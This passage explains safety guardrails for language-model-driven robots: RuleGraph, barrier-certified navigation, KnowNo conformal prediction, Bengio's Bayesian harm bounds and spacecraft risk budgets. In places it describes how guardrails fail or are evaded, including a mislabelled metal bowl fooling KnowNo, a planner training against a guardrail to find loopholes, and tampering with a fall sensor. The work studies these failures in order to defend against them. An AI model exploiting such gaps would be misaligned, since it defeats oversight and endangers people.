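Rejecting the whole oven request would also be a poor result, because putting away the mitt is harmless. Taheri and colleagues designed a guardrail called RuleGraph to separate the harmful parts of a request from the harmless ones. It splits the request into parts, judges each in the context of the whole, and builds a goal from the legitimate ones. It then makes a plan for each safety rule and merges these plans step by step. At every stage, a judge checks the plan and returns any objections to the planner, which can revise the plan up to seven times. If the plan still fails, RuleGraph may change the goal and start again.

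The researchers wrote 97 long requests, most of which mixed safe and dangerous tasks. RuleGraph handled 83.5 per cent correctly and let no attacks through. RoboGuard handled 16.5 per cent correctly and let through 9.3 per cent. The comparison favours RuleGraph, since RoboGuard was never meant to carry out part of a request. RuleGraph also completed all 40 of a separate set of entirely safe requests.

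RuleGraph comes closer to negotiation than the other guardrails here. The judge's objections change the plan, and before planning begins, the system drops any rule that would make a legitimate task impossible. The safety requirements therefore depend partly on the task, as they did when Park and colleagues' filter exempted the cup that an arm had to pick up. If the planner runs into difficulty once planning starts, the system can change the goal but not the rules. Dropping rules is risky because if RuleGraph misclassifies a dangerous task as legitimate, it may drop the rule that would have prevented the harm.

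### A physical cage for a legged robot

None of these plan checks controls how the robot moves. Feng and colleagues point out that a guardrail that works on text does not verify that an action respects the robot's physical limits. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical safety layer beneath a vision-language planner, much like the action gate in the modular design.

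The planner uses the camera image and the instruction to choose a small movement, such as turning 15 degrees or walking 50 centimetres forward. A second program turns this into a target position. If the target is less than 30 centimetres from an obstacle, the program replaces it with a clear spot nearby.

A motion planner then considers hundreds of possible movements for the next 2.5 seconds. It chooses the best one that satisfies a barrier condition, which lets the robot use up at most 5 per cent of its clearance in each 0.05-second step. This is the same speed limit as in the wall example with α = 1 per second. If no movement qualifies, the robot stops.

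In one test, a humanoid collided in all 60 runs without this layer and in none of 60 with it. But for the runs without it, the researchers had also switched off the motion planner and all other obstacle avoidance, so a robot following the language model was almost bound to hit something. A fairer test removed only the barrier condition and kept the motion planner. Over 75 runs with each version, the humanoid collided in a third of the simple tasks and half of the complex ones without the barrier, and in none with it. It completed 75 per cent of the tasks either way, so the barrier did not prevent collisions by keeping the robot still.

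Even with the barrier on, a four-legged robot collided in 20 per cent of simple tasks and 8 per cent of complex ones. It mostly hit things that its older laser scanner missed, such as thin wires and table edges. The safety proof assumes that the obstacle map is correct and that the robot moves exactly as commanded.

The physical layer cannot correct a mistaken goal. In one set of five runs, a robot using Claude as its planner avoided every collision but never reached the object it was supposed to approach. The layer would also let a robot carry a knife to a child if the robot stayed clear of the furniture. The layer changes the planner's targets and movements without giving the planner a reason, so the two do not negotiate here either.

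### When the guardrail makes the planner's mistakes

The physical layer works from measured distances, so it can at least make different mistakes from the planner. A language model that guards another language model may make the same ones. In Ravichandran and colleagues' tests, the planner and the guardrail both ran on GPT-4o. If GPT-4o fails to identify a hammer as a possible weapon, the planner may send the robot to fetch one for an attacker, and the guardrail may have no constraint against it. Sobczak and colleagues also used one model for both jobs, as did Taheri and colleagues.

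Using another developer's model for the guardrail may reduce shared errors less than expected. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* recommends that a guardrail share as little training data as possible with the planner, but acknowledges that this is hard to ensure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same mistakes when they come from the same developer or have the same underlying architecture. It found the same for more accurate models, so choosing the best available model for both the planner and the guardrail could make shared errors more likely.

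Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this in ten language models that acted as judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. A standard formula shows how many independent judges n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

By this formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. If a planner and guardrail had the same correlation and were each wrong on 10 per cent of requests, they would be wrong together on about 3 per cent, by the formula given for cars with two driving systems. The figure for robots could be higher or lower, because Hossain and colleagues studied judges, not planners and guardrails.

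Hiding information from the guardrail prevents some shared errors. RoboGuard's language model is not given the request, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner does not reach it directly. RuleGraph's judge is not given the planner's explanation of why its plan is safe, so it cannot be misled by it. Neither measure helps when both models lack the same knowledge, as with the hammer.

Taheri and colleagues repeated their tests of harmful requests with a Gemini model in place of GPT-4o. RoboGuard let through 10 per cent of the attacks, up from 5.7 per cent. But they replaced the model in both the planner and the guardrail, so the result does not show whether using a different model in each would have caught more attacks.

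## What a confidence level, a harm probability or a risk budget guarantees

In Sobczak and colleagues' framework, a language model scores the risk of a request, but a score of 0.30 has no established link to a particular rate of mistakes. In other researchers' systems, the number comes with a mathematical guarantee, which may limit how often a robot picks the wrong action, how likely an action is to cause harm, or how much risk a whole mission can involve. Each guarantee depends on an assumption about the world, and the number can stay the same when that assumption fails.

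A confidence level is informative only if it is calibrated, that is, if it matches how often the system is right. A planner that gives 80 per cent confidence to each of 100 actions is well calibrated if about 80 of them are correct. Language models can assign high confidence to wrong answers, so their raw scores are not reliably calibrated.

### KnowNo: asking when more than one option remains

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns uncalibrated scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

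1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds E, for an option not on the list.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

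The threshold comes from past cases in which a person has labelled the correct option. Engineers rank these cases by the score that the model gave the correct option, from highest to lowest, and use the score in position k as the threshold:

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

Here N is the number of past cases, ε is the failure rate they are willing to accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 cases and a failure rate of 10 per cent, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 18th highest score is 0.22. A user now asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, and the metal one could start a fire:

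| Option | Score for "the bowl" | Score for "the plastic bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| A. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| B. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| C. Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| D. Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| E. An option not on the list | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For the first request, A and B both reach 0.22, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. For the second, only A remains, so the robot goes ahead.

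The set is guaranteed to contain the correct option at least 90 per cent of the time if the new request comes from the same source as the other 19 cases. The new request is then a 20th case, and its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The system drops the correct option only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20.

This reasoning holds even if the model's scores are poor, because a worse model leads to a lower threshold, which makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87 per cent, above the 85 per cent target. But the robot would have needed help in 86 per cent of cases, up from 67 per cent.

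The 90 per cent is an average over all the sets of past cases engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a threshold with a lower success rate. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the guarantee holds with 99 per cent probability for the set they collected. To guarantee 85 per cent success this way, engineers have to calibrate for about 89 per cent.

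Tasks with several steps need another adjustment, because five steps that are each 90 per cent reliable all succeed only 59 per cent of the time if their failures are independent. KnowNo treats the whole task as one case and gives it the lowest score that any of its correct steps received. Applying the resulting threshold at every step makes the confidence level apply to the whole task.

### What KnowNo's guarantee leaves out

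In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which the language model had only partial information about. KnowNo planned correctly in 76 per cent of 50 trials, against a target of 75 per cent. A robot that never asked for help planned correctly in 41 per cent. KnowNo asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A simpler method based on uncalibrated scores needed help at 72 per cent of steps to plan equally well.

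In an office kitchen, a mobile robot chose the correct plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of its tasks, below the 85 per cent target. The guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution. Ren and colleagues assume that the robot can carry out the action it chooses, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that people answer questions faithfully.

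The guarantee also treats all mistakes equally, so putting an apple in the wrong bin counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. It does not separate harmless failures, where the robot offers two wrong options and the person can stop it, from dangerous ones, where a single wrong option remains and the robot acts without asking.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. *LBAP* (2024), which describes KnowNo as a basic baseline, adds a check on whether each action is feasible. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction, and reports smaller sets and fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. Fine-tuning changes the scores, so engineers then need to set a new threshold using cases that were not in the training data. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies conformal prediction to translating instructions into temporal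 logic, the step at which RoboGuard's language model wrote a rule against turning the oven off.

The main assumption is that new requests resemble the past cases. Suppose the system dropped the correct option in 5 per cent of ordinary past requests and 55 per cent of unusual ones. If 90 per cent of the past requests were ordinary, the overall failure rate is 10 per cent, as promised. If the robot then moves to a home where half the requests are unusual, the failure rate rises to 30 per cent, even though the threshold and the stated guarantee have not changed. *SCP-NL2TL* cites a 2026 extension of conformal methods to this kind of change in the mix of inputs, known as covariate shift.

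An attacker can also break the assumption. If someone sticks a "microwave-safe" label on the metal bowl, option B's score might rise to 0.85 and option A's fall to 0.10. Only B would then reach the threshold, and the robot would put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

### A cautious estimate of harm

KnowNo estimates whether an action is what the user wanted. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tries to bound the probability that an action causes harm. That probability depends on how the world works, which is uncertain, so the guardrail starts with many possible theories and gives each a weight, called a prior. As observations come in, theories that predicted them well gain weight.

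Suppose a robot is about to drive beside a trench, and its guardrail has four theories about the soil, which began with equal weights of 0.25:

| Theory | Weight after observations | Probability that the edge collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm clay | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| Damp clay | 0.30 | 1% |
| Loose fill | 0.07 | 20% |
| Undercut edge | 0.03 | 90% |

The weighted average is about 4.5 per cent. A guardrail that used this average with a rejection threshold of 5 per cent would let the robot drive, even though the true risk would be 20 per cent if the soil were loose fill. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee in which the majority outvotes the one member who is right. Their guardrail instead takes the highest probability of harm given by any plausible theory and rejects the action if that probability exceeds the threshold.

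To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by weight and keeps each one that satisfies

weight of theory ≥ α × (its own weight + the weights of all theories ranked above it)

With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps only the two clay theories, estimates the risk at 1 per cent and allows the action. With α = 0.05, it also keeps loose fill, so it raises its estimate to 20 per cent and rejects the action. With α = 0.02, it keeps all four theories and estimates the risk at 90 per cent.

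If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the estimate. For 90 per cent certainty, δ is 0.1, so with a prior weight of 0.25, α must be below 0.025. With α that low, the guardrail has to include the undercut edge and block the robot, although the average risk was only 4.5 per cent.

This guarantee allows conditions to change over time, but only if the true theory describes those changes and is on the list from the start. If the real danger is a leaking pipe that none of the theories includes, no choice of α will protect the robot. A second version of the guardrail keeps only the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. It assumes independent observations from a source that does not change. Its bound holds only once there is enough data, and there is no general figure for how much is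 enough.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. The bandit had ten arms, and each episode lasted up to 25 turns. If a payoff exceeded a set limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous.

The experiment covered 10,000 episodes at each setting. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent had few explosions but earned little reward. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore does not show that the cautious method balances safety and reward better, although it was very safe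 at low α.

The guardrail was cautious enough to block useful actions because it had to account for so many theories. The payoffs depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which gives 1,024 possible theories with a prior of about 0.001 each. For 90 per cent certainty, α must be below 0.0001, so even a very unlikely theory can block a harmless action. Adding theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but it also lowers the prior on each and makes the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this caution, but suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

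*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that when no algorithm can decide whether a language model's output breaks a rule, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof does not show how often a guard would block permitted outputs in practice.

The researchers also tested a guardrail that had the true theory. With a 10 per cent threshold, even this guardrail allowed many explosions because the risks added up over as many as 25 turns. Risks could add up in the same way over the Lancaster excavator's repeated choices.

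### When the planner finds the estimator's mistakes

With a large α, the guardrail in the bandit experiment overestimated risk more often overall than the theory required, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50 per cent. The overall rate was high because the guardrail overestimated the risk of the less dangerous actions.

The planner's choices can make such errors matter much more. Suppose the planner has 1,000 possible routes, of which ten are dangerous because they pass close to a trench. The guardrail accepts all 990 safe routes and rejects nine of the dangerous ones, so it classifies 99.9 per cent of the routes correctly. If the planner chose at random among the accepted routes, it would take the dangerous one about once in 1,000 trips. But that route is the shortest because it cuts close to the trench, so a planner that minimises distance will choose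 it every time.

If more dangerous options tend to earn higher rewards, any planner that searches many options for the best one, even one that is not malicious, tends to select those whose risk the guardrail has underestimated. A learned planner could make the problem worse by training against the guardrail until it finds loopholes, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem.

In tests on language-model agents, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predicted outcomes more influence over an agent's actions did not steadily improve safety. Using the predictions to constrain the agent could help, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and the agent sometimes completed fewer tasks.

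Tampering with the records of harm can mislead the guardrail in a different way. Suppose one theory predicts when a robot falls, and another predicts when its fall sensor records a fall. Their predictions are identical while the sensor works. If someone disconnects it, the robot can fall without a record, and the evidence then wrongly favours the second theory. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories until the sensor first fails. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could block an agent's first attempt to tamper with the sensor. Once the records are wrong, however, the guardrail may discard the correct theory.

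### LawZero's predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, hopes to build an estimator with no incentive to misreport harm. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a "Scientist AI" whose training rewards it for explaining data, and never for the consequences of its answers. LawZero expects this system to provide guardrails for AI agents.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a guardrail that compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the natural logarithm of the odds by a set threshold or more. Doubling the odds raises the logarithm by 0.69, so a threshold of 0.7 would allow an answer that increased the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. It would also allow a much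 larger absolute increase, from 10 to 18 per cent.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a system-wide limit:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Possible predictors are grouped by how closely they match the ideal one. R_shell is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C_bad is the most that training could multiply that share. The argument for their product being small is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training doesn't push it to do so. But neither factor can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would disprove the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

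The argument covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions or larger agents built around the predictor. These exclusions matter for robots because, even with a completely honest guardrail, a planner that tries many versions of a plan can select for ordinary, uncoordinated mistakes, as it did with the 1,000 routes.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose the guardrail's threshold is an increase of 0.1 in the logarithm of the odds of harm, and each of 100 answers raises it by 0.05. If the increases add, the probability of harm rises from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent, although the guardrail approved every answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the total stays within the system-wide limit, and leave the design of a risk budget to future work.

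### Dividing a mission's risk

Engineers have designed risk budgets for spacecraft, which may be too far from Earth to wait for instructions. *A Risk-Aware Architecture for Resilient Spacecraft Operations* (McGhan, Murray and colleagues, 2015) treats risk as a limited resource. Mission control sets the goals and the acceptable level of risk, and the software's top layer divides that risk among the parts of its plan.

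The top layer uses a simplified version of a planner that Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) described in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*. Users of the full planner can set a separate limit on the probability of each type of failure. In an example with a small passenger aircraft, the limit is 1 per cent for missing a stage of the trip but 0.0001 per cent for entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Ono and colleagues point out that a large penalty for failure in a weighted sum like the Lancaster excavator's cannot guarantee that the probability of failure stays within a limit.

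The budget relies on Boole's inequality, which *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) uses to derive the same rule:

P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If the planner keeps each probability p within its share, and the shares add up to no more than the mission limit, the total risk stays within the limit too. Suppose a rover has a limit of 1 per cent for a trip to two scientific targets, the second of which is near the rim of a crater:

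| Part of the trip | Equal share | Risk used | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive across a plain | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Visit the first target | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| Visit the second target | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| Return across the plain | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Total | 1.00% | 0.52% | 1.00% |

With equal shares, almost half the budget goes unused on the plain. Moving most of this unused risk to the crater lets the rover get closer to the more valuable target without exceeding the mission limit. In tests with a limit of 3 per cent, *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) found that equal shares left the true risk far below the limit, while repeatedly adjusting the shares brought it very close to the limit. The method in *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) moves unused risk to points on a path where the risk exceeds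 their share, which can make an unacceptable plan acceptable.

Boole's inequality holds whether or not the failures are independent, unlike the calculation for cars with two driving systems. A single failure ends the rover's mission, so the total risk is smaller than the sum of the individual risks when failures tend to happen together. The guarantee does depend on the accuracy of each individual probability.

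### How the rover uses its budget

The planner assumes that position errors follow a normal distribution and converts each obstacle's share of the risk into a distance to keep from that obstacle. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 centimetres and the rover passes four obstacles. With a limit of 1 per cent, each obstacle gets 0.25 per cent, and the rover must plan to stay 56 centimetres away. With a limit of one in a million, it must plan to stay about a metre away. In McGhan and colleagues' examples, the path planned with a 1 per cent limit passed very close to the obstacles, while the one-in-a-million path kept a wider margin.

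The simplified planner divides the risk limit equally among the obstacles, but applies the full limit again at each time step. Over 20 steps, the total risk could therefore be up to 20 times the limit. For the limit to cover the whole trip, the planner would also have to divide it among the steps.

A faster layer below the planner follows the route using a more detailed map. In the tests, it drove around an unexpected obstacle without consulting the planner. When a motor weakened and the rover could no longer stay within its power limit, the lower layer reported this to the planner, which responded with a new route and a looser power limit. After the motor failed completely, the planner stopped the rover and contacted the operators, because driving on would have exceeded the mission's risk limit. This resembles the negotiation at the trench, with a minimum level of safety that no message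 between the layers could reduce.

However, the planner sent the lower layer only waypoints and a power limit, not a share of the risk, so a detour close to a rock would not have counted against the budget. McGhan and colleagues tested the software on two simulated rovers and report that it responded as required, but they give no failure rate. Confirming the one-in-a-million limit would take about three million trips without a failure, by the calculation used earlier for trench crossings.

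### When the budget uses the wrong probabilities

A change in the ground can invalidate every obstacle's share of the risk budget. If loose sand doubles the standard deviation of the rover's position error to 40 centimetres, the 56-centimetre margin is only 1.4 standard deviations. The risk at each obstacle rises from 0.25 to about 8 per cent, so the total for four obstacles could reach 32 per cent. Tampering with the navigation software so that it reported half the real error would cause the same increase, because the planner would halve its margins.

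Adjusting the shares can increase the effect of a mistaken risk estimate. Suppose the real risk near the crater is three times what the planner calculates. With equal shares, the rover's total risk would be at most 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.01 = 1.02 per cent, just over the limit. With the adjusted shares, it could reach 0.05 + 0.20 + 2.10 + 0.05 = 2.40 per cent, because the planner has assigned most of the risk budget to the area near the crater, where its estimate is wrong.
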